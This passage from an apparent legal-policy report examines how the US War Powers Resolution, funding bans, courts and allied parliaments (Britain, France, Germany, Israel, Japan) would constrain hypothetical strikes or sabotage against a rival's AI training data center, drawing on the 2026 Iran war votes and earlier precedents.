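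Under section 5(b), the president must end the use of force within 60 days after sending that report or after the deadline for sending it, whichever comes first. Congress can lift the limit by declaring war, authorizing the operation or extending the period by law. The limit also does not apply if Congress is physically unable to meet because of an armed attack on the United States. The president can take up to 30 more days to withdraw US forces if he certifies in writing that their safety requires it.

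Section 5(c) lets Congress order the forces out at any time by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass without sending it to the president.

The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) notes that two other provisions seem at odds with the view some people take that these rules permit a president to fight anyone for 60 days. Under section 8(d), the resolution gives the president no power he would not otherwise have. Section 2(c) lists only three situations in which a president may send forces into hostilities: a declaration of war, a specific statute, or an emergency created by an attack on the United States or its forces. Options C and D fit none of them. Executive branch lawyers answer that section 2(c) states Congress's opinion of the Constitution and does not bind the president, and Congress did place it under the heading "Purpose and policy".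 Even if they are right, section 8(d) means the president still needs a source of power outside the resolution from the first day.

### The calendar for Options C and D

The table assumes that the first missile or bomb lands on day 0 and that the president uses the full 48 hours to report. If the president reported on day 0, each later legal deadline would come two days earlier.

| Day | What happens |
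|---|---|
| 0 | US forces attack. Option C ends the same night. |
| 2 | The president's report is due. |
| 32 | Last day for members to introduce an authorization that qualifies for fast votes |
| 38 | Deadline for the committee in the first house |
| 48 | Deadline for the committee in the second house |
| 58 | Deadline for negotiators to reconcile the two versions |
| 62 | The president must stop unless Congress has approved the operation. |
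| 70 | Planned end of Option D |
| 92 | Latest end of the 30-day extension |

The limit would matter for Option C only if the rival struck back and a longer fight began. Congress would then vote on the wider war after Americans had come under attack, when few members would want to order a withdrawal.

Option D would pass the limit by eight days. The president could claim the extension, but only by certifying that another week of bombing was necessary to bring US forces home safely. That would be hard to believe, because the aircraft return to base after every mission. Congress could instead authorize the campaign before day 62. It has never fully used the fast procedure for such a bill, though it has usually moved faster without that procedure.

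### When does a strike count as hostilities?

The limit depends on the word "hostilities", which the resolution does not define. In its 1973 report, the House committee said it had chosen the word because it was broader than "armed conflict". The word also covered a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired but there was "a clear and present danger of armed conflict".

The State Department gave Congress a much narrower definition in 1975. Its legal adviser wrote that hostilities meant US units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with hostile units, and that imminent hostilities meant a serious risk to US forces from hostile fire. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* argues that the views of the Congress that passed the law should count for more than the views of an executive branch that had tried to veto it. That is the usual way to read a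 statute, but the committee put its explanation in a report rather than in the law, and Congress has known of the State Department's definition for half a century without correcting it.

President Barack Obama narrowed the word further in 2011. When the bombing of Libya reached 60 days, his administration argued that four features together kept it below the level of hostilities:

- The United States played a limited, supporting role in a NATO mission.
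- US forces faced little danger.
- The fighting was unlikely to escalate.
- The United States used limited military means.

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) disagreed, but Obama adopted the argument anyway. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, led by fellow Democrat John Kerry, approved legislation stating that the air strikes were hostilities.

The Trump administration made danger to US forces almost the only test of hostilities. In September 2025 it began bombing boats in the Caribbean that it accused of carrying drugs, and it reported the first strike to Congress under the resolution. In November, as the campaign passed 60 days, a senior official told the *Washington Post* that the resolution covered only operations that put US service members in danger. Drones had carried out most of the strikes, and the boats' crews were too far from any American to shoot back. Just Security finds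 this position inconsistent with the September report. The boats were in international waters and the strikes did not enlarge a US force in a foreign country, so the report made sense only if the first strike counted as hostilities, and the later strikes were of the same kind.

Under the official's theory, a president could bomb people indefinitely without approval from Congress as long as they could not fight back. That is a strange result for a law about starting wars, although OLC also tends to judge the size of a war largely by the risk to Americans.

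These readings give different answers for Option B. Cyber Command's operators would work far from the rival and would not come under fire, so the president's lawyers would say that the operation was not hostilities under the 1975 definition or the boat theory. Under the House report's wording it might be, because sabotaging a nuclear power's most valued project could create a clear danger of armed conflict. Even then, the resolution applies only when the president "introduces" armed forces into such a situation, and lawyers could question whether that covers operators who never left the United States. A president would probably not report Option B under the War Powers Resolution, but the separate 48-hour notice for sensitive military cyber operations would still be due.

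The risk of retaliation for Option C would satisfy even the State Department's definition of imminent hostilities, because a nuclear power, unlike a drug boat, can attack a US destroyer. This would be true even if the missiles were fired from far enough away that, as in the boat strikes, no American was in immediate danger. Trump also notified Congress of comparable one-night attacks on Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. A president who ordered Option C would probably notify Congress too, and say that the operation was over.

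The Libya argument would not work for Option D because the United States would lead the campaign, its pilots would face strong air defenses for ten weeks, and the fighting could escalate to nuclear war. The president would need some other way to avoid the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit.

### Can a ceasefire stop the clock?

Trump claimed in 2026 that a ceasefire could stop the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock. He had reported the war on Iran to Congress on March 2, two days after it began, so the 60-day limit fell on May 1. On April 30, the Senate rejected a sixth resolution to end the war by 47 votes to 50, according to CBS News' *Senate rejects Democrats' 6th Iran war powers resolution ahead of 60-day deadline*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire". A ceasefire had been in place since early April. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia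 Democrat, replied that the statute did not support this.

On May 1 Trump wrote to congressional leaders that the hostilities had "terminated" and that US and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since April 7. Just Security disputes both claims. The US Navy was still blockading Iran's ports, which is an act of war, and on April 19 an American destroyer had fired on and disabled an Iranian ship, which Marines then seized. Three days after the letter, US forces shot down Iranian drones and missiles and destroyed six Iranian speedboats. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then said that Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. The fighting had slowed, but on these facts it had not ended, even by the 1975 definition.

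The letter was also in tension with the State Department's memorandum of April 21. The memorandum relied on an armed conflict that had continued through the ceasefire of June 2025, but ten days later the administration told Congress that another ceasefire had ended hostilities. A lawyer can reconcile the two positions because "armed conflict" and "hostilities" come from different bodies of law, but the administration still benefited from treating the war as ongoing under international law and finished under domestic law.

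President Ronald Reagan set a precedent in 1987 and 1988, when US forces fought Iran repeatedly in the Persian Gulf. He reported each clash as a separate event, sometimes adding that he considered the matter closed, so each new report could start a new 60 days. Critics call this method salami slicing. Treating incidents separately makes some sense when months of calm divide them, but none when a president has planned a single campaign. Under Option D, the president could bomb for eight weeks, announce a pause, and resume with a fresh report. The written ten-week plan would show that the pause was meant to restart the 60 days, but Congress might never see it.

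### How Congress voted on the Iran war

Congress eventually voted against the war by passing H.Con.Res. 86, a concurrent resolution directing Trump to remove US forces from hostilities with Iran. The House passed it on June 3 by 215 votes to 208, according to a legal complaint described in RadarOnline's *Trump's 'Annihilate Iran' Threat Comes Back to Haunt Him in Explosive Lawsuit* (2026). The Senate passed it on June 23 by 50 votes to 48, with four Republicans in favor. *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that this was the first time both houses had passed such an order under the 1973 law. A White House official said that the resolution had no legal force and that the ceasefire had left no hostilities to end.

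The majority lasted only until the next day, June 24, when a separate measure failed in the Senate by 47 votes to 50. Trump and Iran's president had signed a memorandum of understanding on June 17, and Republican leaders argued that another rebuke would weaken the US negotiating position. Alacaci (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, a Republican who had voted for the first resolution, voted "present" on the second to give Trump "more space and leverage" in the talks.

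The ceasefire collapsed two weeks later. Trump notified Congress that military action had restarted on July 7, and by July 22 US forces had struck Iran on twelve consecutive nights, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*. On July 23 the House passed another resolution 214 to 208, while the Senate rejected one of its own 47 to 49. Even if the July fighting started a new 60-day period, that period would have ended by September 7, and US forces kept fighting after that date too.

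On September 15 the House voted against the war for a third time, by 220 to 204. The Los Angeles Times' *House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026) reports that seven Republicans joined the Democrats, up from four in the earlier votes. The Senate rejected a House-passed resolution by 49 to 50 on September 24. After heavy Republican losses in the November elections, it also rejected the September measure, H.Con.Res. 93, by 48 to 51. Murray notes in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran* that Trump had ignored the June resolution. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who had supported the effort in September, now opposed it. He told CBS News that the measure would not go to the president and was "just a statement from Congress" (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*).

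Judging by its record, Congress would probably be too slow to stop Option D. Its first successful vote came 115 days after the war on Iran began, and Option D would last only 70 days. A war with a nuclear power would put members' own voters in much greater danger, which might lead members to act faster against it or to rally behind the president.

### Why the June resolution did not bind the president

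Tillis's remark reflects a Supreme Court decision about immigration. Congress had let the Attorney General suspend deportations but kept the right for either house to cancel a suspension. After the House canceled Jagdish Chadha's suspension, the Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a bill in both houses and presenting it to the president to sign or veto. Two weeks later, the Court also upheld a ruling against a law that let the two houses together cancel a decision without presenting it to the president.

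A concurrent resolution under section 5(c) never reaches the president, so most lawyers think it fails the *Chadha* test. Administrations of both parties have taken that view. The House's own manual, available from govinfo, advises members to read section 5(c) in light of the case.

Some scholars defend section 5(c) by distinguishing it from *Chadha*, where Congress had given power to an official and then tried to control how he used it without passing a new law. They argue that a president who starts an unauthorized war has received no such power, so a concurrent resolution takes nothing away from him and only confirms that Congress has not approved. Kaine made a similar point in November when he said that the president "can't veto the Constitution". The argument is appealing because the usual view reverses the Constitution's rule by letting a president who lacked a majority for war continue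 it until two-thirds of each house voted to stop him. But section 5(c) orders the president to withdraw, even during the first 60 days, and the Court said that an order creating a legal duty must go through the full legislative process.

Even a nonbinding resolution could matter in court. Under the *Youngstown* framework, a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and a vote by both houses is good evidence of that will. Government lawyers would argue that only a law can express the will of Congress, and no court has settled the question.

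After *Chadha*, Congress added a procedure for joint resolutions, which do go to the president. Senators can force a vote on one even if the committee refuses to act, but the House has no matching rule. The Senate first passed such a resolution in December 2018, to end US involvement in Yemen's civil war, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2019). Both houses passed another version in 2019, and Trump vetoed it. He also vetoed a resolution on Iran in 2020. Congress did not come close to overriding either veto.

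The 2026 votes against the war fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. If the same number of members had voted on an override, opponents of the war would have needed 283 votes in the House in September, where they had 220, and 66 in the Senate in June, where they had 50.

The 60-day limit does not have this defect, because Congress enacted it by overriding a veto and it takes effect without another vote. OLC accepted in 1980 that Congress could generally impose it. The Trump White House still insists that the War Powers Resolution is unconstitutional, but Trump did not make that claim in the May 1 letter. He argued instead that he had complied, which left Congress debating the facts of a ceasefire.

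### Can Congress cut off the money?

Congress has stopped a bombing campaign by refusing to pay for it. After the United States signed a peace agreement with North Vietnam in January 1973, American aircraft kept bombing Cambodia. In June Congress passed an immediate ban on funds for the campaign. Nixon vetoed it, and the House failed to override him. But the government's fiscal year at the time began on July 1, and opponents of the bombing were ready to hold up spending bills that Nixon needed. He accepted a ban on funds for combat in Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam after August 15, and the bombing ended that day.

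The ban worked partly because Nixon could not veto it again without also blocking money for his own government. Spending laws also put pressure on officials below the president. Unlike the War Powers Resolution, the Antideficiency Act makes it a crime, punishable by prison, for an official to knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided. An officer therefore has a personal reason to question an order that Congress has refused to fund.

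Officials may get around a funding ban that doesn't cover the right people and sources of money. In 1984 Congress prohibited US intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Members of Reagan's National Security Council staff claimed that the ban did not apply to them and funded the rebels with foreign donations and profits from secret arms sales to Iran.

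Senate opponents of the Iran war turned to funding in late 2026. Senators Tammy Duckworth, Kaine and Jeff Merkley wanted to amend the bill that would keep the government open after December 11. Their amendment, described in *Duckworth, Kaine, Merkley Announce New Amendment to Cut Off Funding* (Currie, 2026), would bar the Pentagon from paying for any use of force against Iran until Congress authorized the war. It defined the use of force as any US military operation or activity, including a naval blockade, which would avoid another dispute about "hostilities". It exempted defense against an attack, intelligence activities, limited support to allies, and the evacuation of Americans.

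The exception for defense could be large. The administration has described most of its operations against Iran as defensive, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026). A lawyer who accepted that description could approve much of the war even under the ban. Congress could limit the exception to attacks already under way, but a president would object that this endangered troops.

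The proposal's prospects were uncertain at the start of December. *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (Rainey, 2026) reports that Democrats offered billions of dollars for new weapons in return for the restrictions, and that the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was open to a deal. But Tom Cole, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, refused to support anything the president opposed. Some Democrats also doubted that threatening a government shutdown would help. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on Cole's committee, said that "shutting the government down does not end the war".

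Congress has little control over Option C through funding. The Pentagon has already bought the missiles and could fire them before most members knew of the plan. Congress could forbid a second strike, but it could not recover the cost of the first. Option D would use far more munitions, and the Pentagon would probably ask Congress to pay for replacements. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the war on Iran cost about $38 billion in its first five months. But such requests usually come after the bombing, and even members who dislike a war hesitate to leave the country short of weapons during a confrontation with a nuclear rival. If they approve the money, a later president can cite their vote as consent, as OLC did after Kosovo.

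A ban modeled on the December amendment would also not cover Option A, because the amendment exempts intelligence activities. Congress would have to name CIA sabotage expressly to prevent it.

### Why courts dismiss war powers lawsuits

Courts usually dismiss these cases because they find that the plaintiff lacks standing or that the dispute is a political question. Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. A political question is one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the president.

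Members of Congress have had trouble with the first requirement. During the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, Representative Tom Campbell used the War Powers Resolution to force votes on the campaign, as the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2015) recounts. The House refused to declare war, split 213 to 213 on authorizing the air strikes, and refused to order a withdrawal. Two days later, Campbell and other members sued, claiming that the bombing violated the Constitution and the War Powers Resolution. The bombing passed the resolution's 60-day limit while the case was pending. In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), a federal appeals court in Washington held that the members lacked standing. The court reasoned that Congress had many ways to stop the war, including passing a law against it or refusing to fund it, and that members who had lost a political fight could not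 continue it in court.

That reasoning is fair when Congress has not clearly opposed the president, but it is less convincing when majorities have voted to stop a war and lack only the two-thirds needed to override a veto. In *Campbell*, Judge Laurence Silberman thought no one could sue because courts had no workable test for what counts as war. Judge David Tatel answered that judges had decided such questions before and could do so again if the right plaintiff appeared.

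Even a soldier deployed in a conflict may lack standing to challenge it. Nathan Smith, an Army captain who served in Kuwait during the campaign against the Islamic State, sued in 2016, claiming that the campaign had passed the 60-day limit and forced him to violate his oath to the Constitution. In *Smith v. Obama*, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly held that he lacked standing. He supported the war and did not claim that fighting in it would harm him, and she did not consider the conflict with his oath an injury. She also held that the case raised a political question, because deciding whether the 2001 and 2002 authorizations covered the Islamic State would require military judgments. An appeals court later treated the case as moot because Smith's situation had changed.

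In a newer suit, filed on September 24, 2026, NIAC Action, an advocacy group for Iranian Americans, asked a federal court in Washington to declare the Iran war unconstitutional. Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional* explains that the group bases its standing on members whose relatives in Iran were injured or lost property in the bombing. These injuries are far more concrete than Smith's, but the relatives in Iran are not the plaintiffs, so the judge may ask whether the group's members have suffered a legal injury of their own. The group did not initially ask the court to halt the war, perhaps because a judge would find it easier to state the law than to give orders to the military.

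### Could the owner of the bombed data center sue?

The owner of the data center in Option C would have an obvious injury to sue over, but would probably still lose. The closest case arose from the US cruise missile strike that destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan on August 20, 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa. President Bill Clinton said the plant was connected to Osama bin Laden and involved in making chemical weapons. Its owner, Salah Idris, insisted it made only medicine, and outside investigators questioned the American evidence.

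The owners first sought $50 million under the constitutional rule that the government must pay for private property it takes. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2004. It held that judges could not review the president's decision to treat the plant as enemy property, and that the government owes no compensation for destroying such property in war.

The owners also asked a court in Washington to declare that the attack violated international law and that officials had defamed them. In *El-Shifa v. United States* (2010), the full appeals court dismissed these claims as political questions. To decide them, judges would have had to determine whether the president's reasons for the attack were true. The court thought the Constitution left this to the elected branches, even if the president had made a terrible mistake. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

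The owner of the data center would be in a weaker position than Idris in two ways. A chemist could have tested whether Idris's plant handled a nerve agent, but the case for bombing the data center would rest on a forecast of what a finished AI system could do and how the rival would use it. Judges who would not examine the soil samples in Idris's case are unlikely to evaluate that forecast. The owner's links to the rival's government would also make it easier for the president to call the property hostile.

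An American company that owned equipment in the building might have a somewhat stronger claim, because the Constitution protects its property more clearly than a foreigner's. It would still face the rule that the government need not pay for what it destroys in combat, and it would have to explain why its equipment was being used to train the rival's system.

### What might bring a court to rule?

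Courts may still be able to hear claims based on statutes after *El-Shifa*. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the Washington appeals court, agreed that the owners should lose because their claims had no legal basis, but he objected to calling them political questions. He wrote that the Supreme Court had never used the political question doctrine to dismiss a claim that the executive had violated a statute. Kavanaugh is now on the Supreme Court. In 2012, before he joined, the Court ruled that judges could decide whether a law on passports unconstitutionally limited the president's power over foreign affairs. A dispute about the 60-day limit would also concern what a statute means and whether it is valid.

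Courts have enforced such limits before. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a ship leaving a French port. He had followed the president's instructions, but Congress had authorized seizing only ships sailing to French ports. The case is old and concerned one ship, but it shows that a presidential order does not always excuse violating a statute that limits the use of force.

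A clear conflict between the branches would also help a suit get heard. When 54 members of Congress sued in 1990 to stop President George H. W. Bush from attacking Iraq, Judge Harold Greene rejected the claim that courts could never decide what counts as war. He dismissed the suit as premature because a majority of Congress had not taken a position. In June 2026, majorities of both houses took a position on Iran. Greene's opinion does not bind other judges, and a judge could avoid the issue by citing *Chadha*, but the argument that such a suit is premature is weaker than it was in 1990.

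One house of Congress might therefore be the best plaintiff. In July 2026 Representative Gregory Meeks introduced a resolution that would require the Speaker to go to court to enforce the June vote, according to Common Dreams' *As Trump Ignores War Powers Votes, Groups Urge Congress to Sue*. A House suit would avoid part of the problem in *Campbell*, in which individual members had sued on their own behalf. The House would have an even better chance if the president spent money on a war after Congress had banned the spending. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington let the House sue over money that Trump had used for a border wall without its approval. The Supreme Court later set that decision aside because the dispute had ended, so the House could cite its reasoning but courts would not have to follow it.

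Under Option D, a pilot ordered to fly over the rival's territory after day 62 would have a stronger claim than Smith had, because the pilot would personally risk death and the court could tell from a calendar that the limit had passed. During the Vietnam War, a federal appeals court in New York allowed soldiers who had been ordered to Vietnam to sue, but it then found that Congress had approved the war.

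The president would still benefit from the time litigation takes. In July 1973 a federal judge in New York, Orrin Judd, ordered an end to the bombing of Cambodia in a suit by Representative Elizabeth Holtzman and several Air Force officers. An appeals court suspended the order before it took effect. Justice William Douglas restored it on August 4, and the other justices overruled him within hours. Four days later the appeals court threw out the case as a political question. These rulings took two weeks, even with judges working unusually fast, while Option D would continue for only eight days after the limit.

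## How do US allies authorize such action?

The leaders of Britain, France and Israel could order an attack like Option C within hours and without a vote in parliament. A German government would normally need a vote first, and a Japanese prime minister could use force only once an armed attack had begun. These rules matter to a US president who wants an ally to join an attack, and also when the United States acts alone, because it keeps aircraft, fuel and intelligence posts on allied soil. In early 2026 Britain reportedly refused to let US bombers use its bases for the first strikes on Iran.

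### Who can order a British strike?

The British prime minister can order a strike under the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name without a statute. The House of Lords Constitution Committee, quoted in Full Fact's *Does parliament get a vote on military intervention?*, concluded that Parliament "has no legal role" in approving the use of the armed forces.

The UK also has a convention about consulting the House of Commons before military action, which politicians treat as binding although courts do not enforce it. Tony Blair let the Commons vote before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. In 2011 the government accepted that the Commons should have a chance to debate before troops go into action, except in an emergency. In evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, the constitutional scholar Gavin Phillipson described a "clear and long-established convention"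 that the prime minister or cabinet exercises the war power. He expected more debate about the role of the Commons.

The convention looked strongest on August 29, 2013, when the Commons voted 285 to 272 against military action in Syria. The Hansard Society's *Does Parliament decide on war?* notes that David Cameron was the first prime minister since 1782 to lose a vote on military action. He accepted the result, although he could legally have gone ahead.

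Later governments found exceptions. In April 2018 Theresa May joined the US and French missile strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites without asking the Commons first. The Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action* reports that she made a statement afterwards but held no retrospective vote. Fikfak and Hooper (2018), in *Whither the War Powers Convention*, set out the government's four reasons:

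- A debate would have made the operation less effective.
- It would have exposed secret intelligence.
- It would have revealed allies' plans and put their forces at risk.
- The strikes were lawful, and Parliament had already agreed to their legal basis.

A prime minister could give the first three reasons for almost any surprise attack. Britain also bombed the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, in January 2024 without a prior Commons vote. The Week's *Houthi air strikes* quotes a Commons research briefing that found "little consistency" in how governments had consulted the House. The convention is therefore more likely to give the Commons a vote on a long deployment that ministers announce in advance than on a single night of missile strikes.

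The UK Parliament's *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill*, a backbench bill from the 2024–26 session, would have turned the convention into law and required approval before ministers let other countries use British bases for armed conflict. Such bills rarely pass.

### British sabotage under section 7

For secret sabotage like Option A, a British minister would sign an authorization under section 7 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*. The act gives the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) the job of gathering information about people abroad and performing "other tasks" relating to their actions or intentions. The phrase "other tasks" is the closest the act comes to describing covert action.

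A Section 7 authorization protects British officers from prosecution or civil suits in the United Kingdom for authorized acts abroad. The Secretary of State, in practice usually the foreign secretary, must be satisfied that the acts are necessary for the agency's functions. There must also be arrangements to ensure that officers do no more than necessary and that the "nature and likely consequences" of their acts will be reasonable. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees the use of these powers, explained in its 2017 report that an authorization can cover one act or a range of activities.

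An authorization lasts six months, and the minister can renew it. In an urgent case, a senior official may sign one if the minister has expressly approved it, but it then lapses after the fifth working day.

In 2001, Parliament extended section 7 to GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, and to acts by officers in Britain against equipment they believe to be abroad. An officer in England could therefore carry out Option B under the same kind of authorization. If the intrusion also collected people's communications or private data, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 could require a separate warrant, which a senior judge would have to approve.

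The British procedure restricts the decision more than a US finding does, but requires less disclosure to the legislature. A finding has no expiry date, and section 3093 does not require the president to consider whether the consequences would be reasonable. A British minister would have to consider that question, and the danger of nuclear retaliation would make it difficult to answer. But nothing in section 7 requires the minister to tell Parliament. The Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of members of both houses, oversees the agencies but normally cannot examine an ongoing operation. At least eight members of Congress would normally know of Option A before it began, while perhaps no member of Parliament outside the government would.

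### France: notice in three days, a vote after four months

The French constitution makes the president head of the armed forces, but it also gives the government control over them and makes the prime minister responsible for national defense. These overlapping powers could cause trouble when the president and prime minister belong to rival parties, but in practice presidents have decided on strikes.

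Under Article 35 of France's constitution, as amended in 2008, the government must inform parliament of a military intervention abroad within three days of its start and explain its aims. Parliament may debate the intervention but may not vote on it at that stage. If the intervention lasts longer than four months, the government needs parliament's authorization to continue, and it can ask the National Assembly, the lower house, to make the final decision.

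Under these rules, a French version of Option C would be over before the government officially informed parliament. This happened in 2018, when French forces struck Syria on April 14 and parliament debated the attack two days later. Option D, at ten weeks, would also end before the vote required at four months, though it would exceed the American 60-day limit.

The French parliament has less oversight of secret operations. The foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, is part of the defense ministry, and governments have not treated its clandestine work as an intervention that they must announce under Article 35. Parliament has a delegation for intelligence, but the law bars it from receiving information about current operations. The best-known French sabotage operation is the 1985 sinking of the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in a New Zealand harbor. A photographer drowned. Twenty years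 later, *Le Monde* published an account in which Pierre Lacoste, who led the DGSE at the time of the sinking, wrote that President François Mitterrand had personally approved the plan. The operation had political consequences only after New Zealand police caught two of the agents.

The French defense code lets state services enter the computers behind a cyberattack and neutralize its effects if the attack threatens the country's security, economy or capacity to wage war. The rival in the invented case has launched no such attack, so this power would not cover Option B. The French president would have to use the military's offensive cyber units, which France has publicly acknowledged since 2019. A 2018 law protects French service members from prosecution for digital operations abroad, as it does for conventional ones, if they respect international law.

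### Germany: consent before the soldiers leave

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before it sends armed forces into an armed operation abroad. The Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005 sets out how the government obtains that consent.

The German government submits a request to the Bundestag that states the mission's purpose, area, legal basis, duration, cost and maximum number of troops. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot rewrite it. It can also withdraw its consent later. For minor missions, consent follows automatically unless a parliamentary group or 5 percent of members ask for a debate within seven days.

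The act allows approval after a mission begins if the danger is too pressing to wait, or if public debate would endanger the people soldiers are trying to rescue. The government must then seek approval without delay and end the mission if the Bundestag refuses. In a 2015 case about an evacuation from Libya in 2011, the Constitutional Court ruled that if an urgent mission ends before the Bundestag can take it up, the government does not need a retrospective vote but must promptly give members a full account.

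German governments have held that military cyber operations need the same legal basis as other uses of the armed forces. But Option B might not count as an armed operation under the 2005 act, since it would damage no equipment and endanger no soldiers.

Under German law as it stood in 2025, the foreign intelligence service, the BND, had detailed powers to collect information but no clear power to carry out sabotage. In December 2025, German media described a draft reform that would let the BND do so if the government declared a special intelligence situation and a parliamentary panel agreed. The panel's members of parliament would then have a veto over covert action, which no member of Congress has.

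### Israel and the vote of June 2025

Israel may begin a war only by a decision of the government, meaning its ministers as a group. This rule is in section 40 of the Basic Law on the Government, part of the country's partly codified constitution. In 2018 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, extended the rule to major military operations that are almost certain to lead to war and let the full government delegate the decision to a smaller committee, the security cabinet. That April it also allowed the prime minister and defense minister to decide by themselves in extreme circumstances, but it removed that provision in July.

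The Knesset does not vote on the war. The government must inform the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee as soon as possible, and the prime minister must notify the full Knesset. Under one clause, Section 40 does not prevent military action needed to defend the state. A prime minister could try to use that clause for a small strike, but bombing a nuclear power would be hard to describe as anything but a step toward war.

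Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 shows how short the formal approval stage can be. Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024. The security cabinet met on the evening of June 12, and Israeli media reported that ministers approved the attack unanimously. According to those reports, officials had announced the meeting as a discussion of the hostages in Gaza to avoid alerting Iran. The first bombs fell before dawn the next day.

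The vote therefore came after months of planning, when refusing would have been difficult. Ministers, including leaders of several parties, still shared responsibility for the decision. No comparable rule requires a US president to get the cabinet's agreement.

Secret sabotage needs less approval than open war. No statute defines the powers of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, which answers directly to the prime minister. Israeli lawyers trace its authority to the government's general power to carry out tasks that the law assigns to nobody else. A Knesset subcommittee hears about secret operations behind closed doors. An operation in June 2025 combined sabotage with open war, when the Mossad disabled air defenses using drones and other weapons it had hidden inside Iran. Section 40 should also apply to a covert operation that counts as military action and is almost certain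 to start a war.

### Japan: force after an attack, disruption before one

Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war, and Japanese governments have interpreted it to allow force only in self-defense. The security laws of 2015 slightly widened what counts as self-defense. Japan may now use force if someone attacks it, or if an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's survival and puts its people's lives and basic rights in clear danger. In both cases, Japan must have no other suitable means and must use only the minimum force necessary.

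Japan's prime minister gives the order after a cabinet decision. The Diet, the country's parliament, must normally approve beforehand, but in an emergency the prime minister may act first and seek approval afterwards. If the Diet refuses, the forces must withdraw. Since 2022 Japan has been acquiring missiles that can hit bases in an enemy's territory, but its government still rules out striking before an attack has begun. Option C would not meet that condition, because training an AI system is not an attack.

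Japan might enter the conflict later if the rival retaliated against US forces and the Japanese government decided that this threatened Japan's survival. Even then, it could face a legal obstacle, because Shinzo Abe's government told the Diet during the 2015 debates that Japan would not use force to help a country that had attacked unlawfully.

Japan's active cyber defense law, passed in May 2025, allows action at an earlier stage. It lets the police enter and disable servers that hackers are using for serious attacks, including servers abroad. The prime minister can assign the task to the armed forces if a foreign actor is behind a highly organized attack. A new independent commission must normally approve each operation in advance, and officials must consult the foreign minister before acting against a server in another country. If there is no time to get approval, they can act and notify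 the commission afterwards. The law required these powers to take effect within eighteen months of promulgation, by late November 2026.

Japan's law would not cover Option B, because it is meant for computers that take part in harmful intrusions or are about to, and the data center is training a model. Japan's procedure is still unusual because the government must go through an outside body before starting a cyber operation, which Section 394 of the US code does not require.

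### The five systems compared

The table describes the normal procedure in each country. The times are estimates for a government that already has a military plan.

| State | Who can order an open strike | Who approves secret sabotage or a cyber operation | Speed | Legislative check on a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Prime minister | Usually the foreign secretary, under section 7 | Hours | Prior debate by convention, with exceptions for urgency and secrecy |
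| France | President | President, through the DGSE or the military | Hours | Notice within three days; vote after four months |
| Germany | Government, with the Bundestag's consent | No clear power for BND sabotage in 2025; military cyber operations need the same basis as other missions | Days | Prior vote; later approval in an emergency |
| Israel | Government or security cabinet | Prime minister, for the Mossad | Hours | Notice to the Knesset and its committee as soon as possible |
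| Japan | Prime minister, after an attack has begun | Independent commission, for disabling servers used in attacks | Hours to days | Prior approval; later approval in an emergency |

Of the possible partners in Option C, France would face the fewest domestic obstacles to taking part. But even a government that can act within hours may refuse because its lawyers consider the attack illegal.

### Option C in London and Berlin

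Suppose Britain had discovered the training run and its prime minister wanted to fire the missiles from a British submarine. The first obstacle would be the attorney general, the government's chief legal adviser. In 2004 the attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, told the House of Lords that Britain could use force against an imminent attack but not against "a threat that is more remote". In 2017 one of his successors, Jeremy Wright, took a more flexible view of imminence, accepting that the scale of the harm and the chance that there would be no later opportunity to stop it were relevant. Those factors would help the prime minister, but Wright was still describing an attack that someone intended to make. The rival in this hypothetical case has no known plan to attack, so the attorney general would probably advise that the strike would be unlawful.

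Legal advice against an action would carry more weight in the UK than in Washington. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) quotes the Ministerial Code, which says ministers have an "overarching duty to comply with the law, including international law and treaty obligations". The US Office of Legal Counsel has advised that the UN Charter does not limit the president's constitutional power. But the code's rules are political, and the prime minister decides what happens to ministers who break them. The armed forces might be a stronger check. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, their chief, Admiral Michael Boyce, demanded a clear assurance that the war was lawful.

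If the attorney general approved, the remaining steps could take a day. The prime minister would consult senior ministers, give the order and cite the 2018 reasons for not telling the Commons. The need for surprise would be a valid reason here, but the fourth would not be available, because Parliament has never agreed that a country may bomb a laboratory out of fear of what will be built there. The Commons could vote the government out the following week, but the strike would already have destroyed the data center.

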